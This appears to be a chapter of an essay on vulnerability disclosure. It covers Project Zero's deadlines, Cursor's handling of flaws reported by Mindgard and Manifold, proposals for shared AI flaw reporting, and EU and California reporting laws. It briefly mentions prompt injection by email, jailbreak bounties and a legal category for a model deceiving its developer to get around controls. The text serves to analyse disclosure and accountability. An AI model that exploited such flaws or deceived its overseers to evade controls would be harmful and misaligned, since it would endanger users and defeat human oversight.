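Project Zero is a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. Project Zero (2019) explains the deadlines it sets for vendors:

- The vendor has 90 days to release a fix. If it does, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install it.
- If the vendor commits to releasing a fix within 14 days after the deadline, Project Zero may wait for it.
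- Otherwise, Project Zero publishes the details on day 90, whether or not a fix exists.
- If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor has only seven days.

Google's researchers had previously let vendors choose the disclosure date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. Project Zero has made exceptions to its own deadlines in only 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest was 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors.

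Project Zero's most relevant rule applies when a vendor calls a report invalid or says it won't fix the flaw. The team then publishes the technical details, marks the report "WontFix" and adds its own assessment of the vendor's answer. It reasons that if the vendor doesn't consider the flaw a security problem, the usual reasons for secrecy no longer apply. A vendor that believes its label should have no objection, but a vendor cannot dismiss a flaw it privately considers dangerous and also keep the details secret.

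In the cost model, a deadline raises q, the chance that the vendor gets caught withholding the label. With the earlier numbers, if the vendor is certain to get caught, the damage needed to make the label worthwhile falls from $2.75 million to $275,000. A deadline also makes withholding the label more expensive by raising p, the chance that somebody exploits the open flaw.

Vendors usually meet the deadline. Project Zero counted 1,927 flaws between February 2015, when it introduced the 14-day grace period, and July 2025. Vendors fixed 84.5% of them within 90 days and another 12.4% within the grace period. The remaining 60 flaws (3.1%) became public without a patch. Project Zero also reports that one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

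These figures cover only reports with the status "New" or "Fixed", so a report that the vendor refused doesn't lower the success rate, and the figures don't show how well the deadline corrects labels. Project Zero says that such disagreements are rare and that vendors' triage improved significantly once it began publishing refused reports, but it gives no numbers for either claim. The figures also have no comparison group, though Arora and colleagues' finding that disclosure speeds up patches is consistent with them.

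Since July 2025, Project Zero has also announced each new report within about a week. Each announcement names the vendor, the product and the deadline but gives no technical details. Willis (2025) explains that one company's fix often takes a long time to reach other companies' products that use its software. The announcements also make it harder for a vendor to forget a report. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed six overdue reports on November 3, 2026. Five concerned Google's Android or Pixel products, and two of those had been open for 231 days. Project Zero evidently doesn't exempt Google, its employer, but a deadline doesn't guarantee a fix.

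Critics usually object that publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. Project Zero replies that it normally discloses only one part of an attack, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could find another flaw. This reply is convincing for a mistake deep inside an image decoder, but less so for flaws that are easy to exploit, which Project Zero itself says attackers prefer. Many AI failures are easy to exploit, since a prompt injection may require only a well-written email.

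### Mindgard and Cursor

In July 2026 the security company Mindgard published *Cursor 0day*, which describes a flaw in the coding assistant Cursor that was very easy to exploit. When a developer opened a project on Windows, Cursor looked for Git, a standard tool for tracking changes to code, in several places, including the project's own folder. If a stranger had put a program with Git's file name there, Cursor ran it without the developer's approval. Mindgard demonstrated this with a renamed copy of the Windows calculator, which Cursor opened repeatedly.

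| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 15, 2025 | Mindgard finds the flaw and emails Cursor's published security address |
| Following weeks | Cursor's head of security blames a failed automation for the lack of an answer and invites Mindgard into a private bounty program |
| After Mindgard resubmits | The program closes the report as "informative" and out of scope; after Mindgard objects, HackerOne reopens it and reproduces the flaw |
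| February to April 2026 | Mindgard asks for updates and gets no answer |
| July 13 | Cursor fixes the flaw, according to a statement it gave the press |
| July 14 | Mindgard publishes |
| July 17 | VulnCheck, another security company, publishes a CVE |
| August | Cursor announces a fix on its own website |

Mindgard waited 211 days. Under Project Zero's rule, the details would have become public in mid-March. Mindgard counted at least 197 new versions of Cursor in the meantime, so Cursor's developer could ship changes quickly.

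A Cursor spokesperson first told a reporter that "we are addressing this", according to It's FOSS's *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users*. But Cursor's *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* then said that the flaw was out of scope for its bounty. The company argued that customers share responsibility for the contents of the projects, prompts and tools they bring into Cursor, because they choose them. It added that the flaw affected only Windows and that customers could turn on Workspace Trust, a feature that opens unfamiliar projects in a restricted mode. It apologized for not telling Mindgard about its decision sooner.

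The argument about responsibility has some merit, since developers run other people's code all the time and a bounty program couldn't pay for every danger in a hostile project. But a developer who opens a project to read it hasn't decided to run anything. Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* points out that Workspace Trust was off by default and that its restricted mode disables the AI features people use Cursor for. Several other programming tools had the same flaw, and their makers treated it as a vulnerability and fixed it. Cursor applied a rule about prompts and agents to an ordinary Windows programming error that didn't involve a language model.

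There is no record of Cursor assigning a CVE for this flaw. VulnCheck assigned one three days after the publication, in *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026), and rated the severity 8.8. At that point the US government's assessment in the record mentioned a demonstration of the attack but no use by criminals. Mindgard had advised companies to block the file with AppLocker or a similar Windows feature.

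The date of the repair is less clear. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability*, reports that Cursor patched the flaw shortly before Mindgard published, but Cursor's first statement on its website didn't mention a fix. In *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, a customer wrote that their security team had barred their company from using Cursor and wouldn't accept press reports as proof of a repair. The customer's own tests suggested the flaw was gone. In August, Cursor confirmed that it had changed how the program looks for Git and told users to install version 3.13.25 or later.

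Whichever date is right, Cursor went seven months without a visible repair and then made one around the time of publication. The failed automation may explain the first few weeks of delay, but not the months after HackerOne had reproduced the flaw. The threat of publicity better explains the timing, although nobody outside Cursor has seen its internal schedule. Mindgard sells security testing for AI products, so it also stood to benefit from publicity, but half a year of unanswered messages would have frustrated anyone.

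### Faster repair, same label

On July 20, six days after Mindgard published, another security company, Manifold Security, reported a related flaw in Cursor. *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how Cursor's command-line agent could run a command from a stranger's project before asking whether the user trusted the project. Cursor released a fix on July 23, closed the report as "informative" on July 29 and published no advisory.

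Cursor closed the report because the user had to open a hostile project first and because Manifold had not shown a way around Workspace Trust. Manifold replied that the user also had to open a hostile project in a 2025 Cursor flaw, where a file in the same directory started an attacker's program. That flaw got a CVE with a severity of 8.8. The newly reported flaw is somewhat less dangerous because it required the user to turn on a particular feature, but Cursor didn't mention this difference in the reasons Manifold reported.

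This is one of the clearest examples of a company fixing a flaw while denying that it was a security problem. The fix put the command behind the trust prompt, which is hard to explain if running it before the prompt had no security impact. Cursor's repair time had fallen from seven months to three days, perhaps because of Mindgard's publication or because this report reached the right people immediately, but its labeling hadn't improved. Users who hadn't updated learned about the flaw from Manifold. According to Manifold, those who had updated were still exposed to a related gap in the sandbox.

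A deadline therefore does much more to get a failure fixed than to get it classified as a bug. A vendor can meet the deadline with a quiet fix, and customers never learn what changed unless the finder publishes anyway. Many finders can't publish. OpenAI's and Anthropic's private programs that pay for jailbreaks require a nondisclosure agreement, so participants can't enforce a deadline by threatening to publish.

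### One report for many recipients

Somebody who finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' models may have to fill in five forms, each with different criteria for a valid report. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed a process for such failures modeled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure. They chose the word "flaw" because the existing system has little precedent for judging the harm a model can do. Their proposal includes an independent panel to settle disputes, so the vendor wouldn't make the final decision on whether a report is valid.

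*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and many colleagues, proposed that people who find flaws use a standard report, and that a central body pass these reports to everyone affected. It also proposed that companies accept reports of a broad range of flaws and promise not to punish good-faith research, which is called a safe harbor. Without a safe harbor, a researcher who tests a model's safeguards may be breaking the terms of service and can lose their account or face a lawsuit. The threat is most serious for researchers who report failures outside a bounty's scope, because a promise that covers only authorized testing doesn't protect them.

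The UK's NCSC and AI Security Institute were more cautious in guidance published in September 2025. They supported programs for reporting ways around a model's safeguards, as long as the developer defines the scope clearly and has already done its own testing. They also warned that these programs alone don't make a model safe. The guidance is voluntary and lets the developer set the scope, so it helps with badly organized programs more than with biased ones.

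In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a working version of the standard report. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems. Only three let people report anonymously, and the number of fields ranged from 7 on OpenAI's security form to 53 on MITRE's form for AI attacks. They found little evidence that AI companies pass reports on to competitors whose models might share the flaw. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations between June and August 2025, and some of these experts tried the form on real flaws they had found.

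FLARE-AI first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material is illegal in many places, even as evidence, so answering "yes" to the last question ends the submission and brings up advice on where to report it. Otherwise, the person reporting the flaw must complete six fields and can fill in up to 30. They can then download the report or send it to any of dozens of companies, government agencies and public databases at once.

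FLARE-AI uses a definition of a flaw that resembles the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability but also covers violations of policies on safety and other undesirable effects, so it accepts reports of jailbreaks, hallucinations and biased answers. Finders don't have to choose between "vulnerability" and "content issue" before anyone will read their report.

In the cost model, a shared report mainly raises q. A company that refuses it knows that a public database, a coordinator such as CERT/CC and perhaps three competitors have the same report. If one competitor accepts the flaw, the refusal is harder to defend. Reporting also takes the finder much less time, which should bring in flaws that people now post on social media or keep to themselves.

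Making reports easier to send also creates work for the people who receive them, as curl's maintainers have found. If a finder can send an AI-written report of a nonexistent flaw to 30 organizations with one click, 30 triagers may each spend an hour on it. The structured fields should make bad reports quicker to reject, but Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure the effect on the number of reports and the time needed to assess them.

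Adoption of FLARE-AI is still early. Several of the organizations that helped design it have committed to receiving reports through it, which is a smaller commitment than agreeing to act on them. A company could connect its inbox to the system, announce its support for outside research and still close the same reports as "informative". The form has no equivalent of the independent panel that Cattell and colleagues proposed, and it can't grant a safe harbor on a company's behalf.

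### What three laws require companies to report

Lawmakers can define an event that a company must report whatever the company calls it. Three laws do this for software or AI, and they differ a good deal in what sets off the duty:

| Law | What a company must report | First deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A vulnerability in its product that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | 24 hours | Reporting duty from September 11, 2026 |
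| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Main high-risk rules postponed until at least December 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving one of the most powerful models | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force since January 1, 2026 |

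The Cyber Resilience Act is the most relevant of the three to disputes over vulnerability labels. It applies to software and devices sold in the EU and defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, regardless of the vendor's bounty scope. After the first warning, the vendor must send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. It must also tell affected users, even if it would prefer to fix the flaw quietly.

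The duty begins only when the vendor has reliable evidence that a malicious attacker has used the flaw. Lazarus's attack through the AppLocker driver would qualify, and if Microsoft knew about it long before the patch, it would have had to report it then. EchoLeak and Mindgard's Cursor flaw wouldn't qualify, since only researchers are publicly known to have used them. A vendor that keeps poor records of attacks will have less to report, so the law gives vendors a small incentive not to look for attacks.

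Outsiders can weaken that incentive. The act lets anyone report a vulnerability to the authorities, who must inform the vendor if attackers are exploiting it, so the vendor can no longer say that it didn't know. From December 2027, vendors must also publish information about the vulnerabilities they have fixed once an update is available. This should discourage quiet fixes more than the current duty does, though a vendor can still argue that a change only strengthened the product and didn't fix a vulnerability. Chatbots used only through a website may fall outside the act, which mainly covers products and the online services they need to work.

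The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that leads "directly or indirectly" to one of the listed harms, whether or not anyone finds a vulnerability. A company therefore can't avoid reporting just by calling the incident misuse. But the duty to report begins once the provider has established a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. OpenAI disputes this kind of link in the Raine case. The provider investigates before it has to report, and it knows that its conclusion may later help a plaintiff.

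The main high-risk rules are still some way off, but makers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for these reports, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights.

California's threshold is much higher, and none of the data leaks in Copilot, Gemini or Claude Code comes close to meeting it. SB 53 covers the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model, if either kills or injures someone. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed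 to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Members of the public can also report such incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The state keeps the reports confidential and will publish only anonymous summaries, the first due in 2027. Officials may therefore learn about a failure long before the product's users do.

Fines change D, the damage a vendor suffers if it is caught. Breaking the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Suppose a vendor expects a fine of $15 million. In the cost model, withholding the label saves it $275,000, so it will report if the chance of getting caught is above 1.8%. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so the chance of getting caught would have to be above 27.5%. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, which raises these thresholds,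 but a confidential report costs a company less than a public label does, which lowers them.

Under all three laws, the company is the first to decide whether an event meets the definition. Regulators can overrule it, but only if they hear about the event from someone else, such as an employee, a victim or a finder. The legal duties therefore depend on outside reporting and on people who are free to publish. The laws also came into force too recently to show whether companies report more than they otherwise would.

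### Which costs each remedy changes

None of these remedies directly changes s, the share of the harm that the vendor bears, as liability law does. They work on the other terms of the cost model:

| Remedy | Terms it changes | Effect on the vendor | How to comply without changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bounty | r and n·r | Paying for a report no longer depends on a repair or sets a precedent for security rewards | Move security reports into the cheaper program |
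| Publication deadline | q and p | A refusal becomes public on a known date, and the open flaw becomes riskier | Make a quiet fix just before the deadline |
| Shared reporting and safe harbor | q, plus the cost of reading reports | Others hold the same report and may accept it | Receive every report and close it as "informative" |
| Legal reporting duty | D, and q if outsiders can report too | Silence can lead to a fine | Decide that the event doesn't meet the definition |
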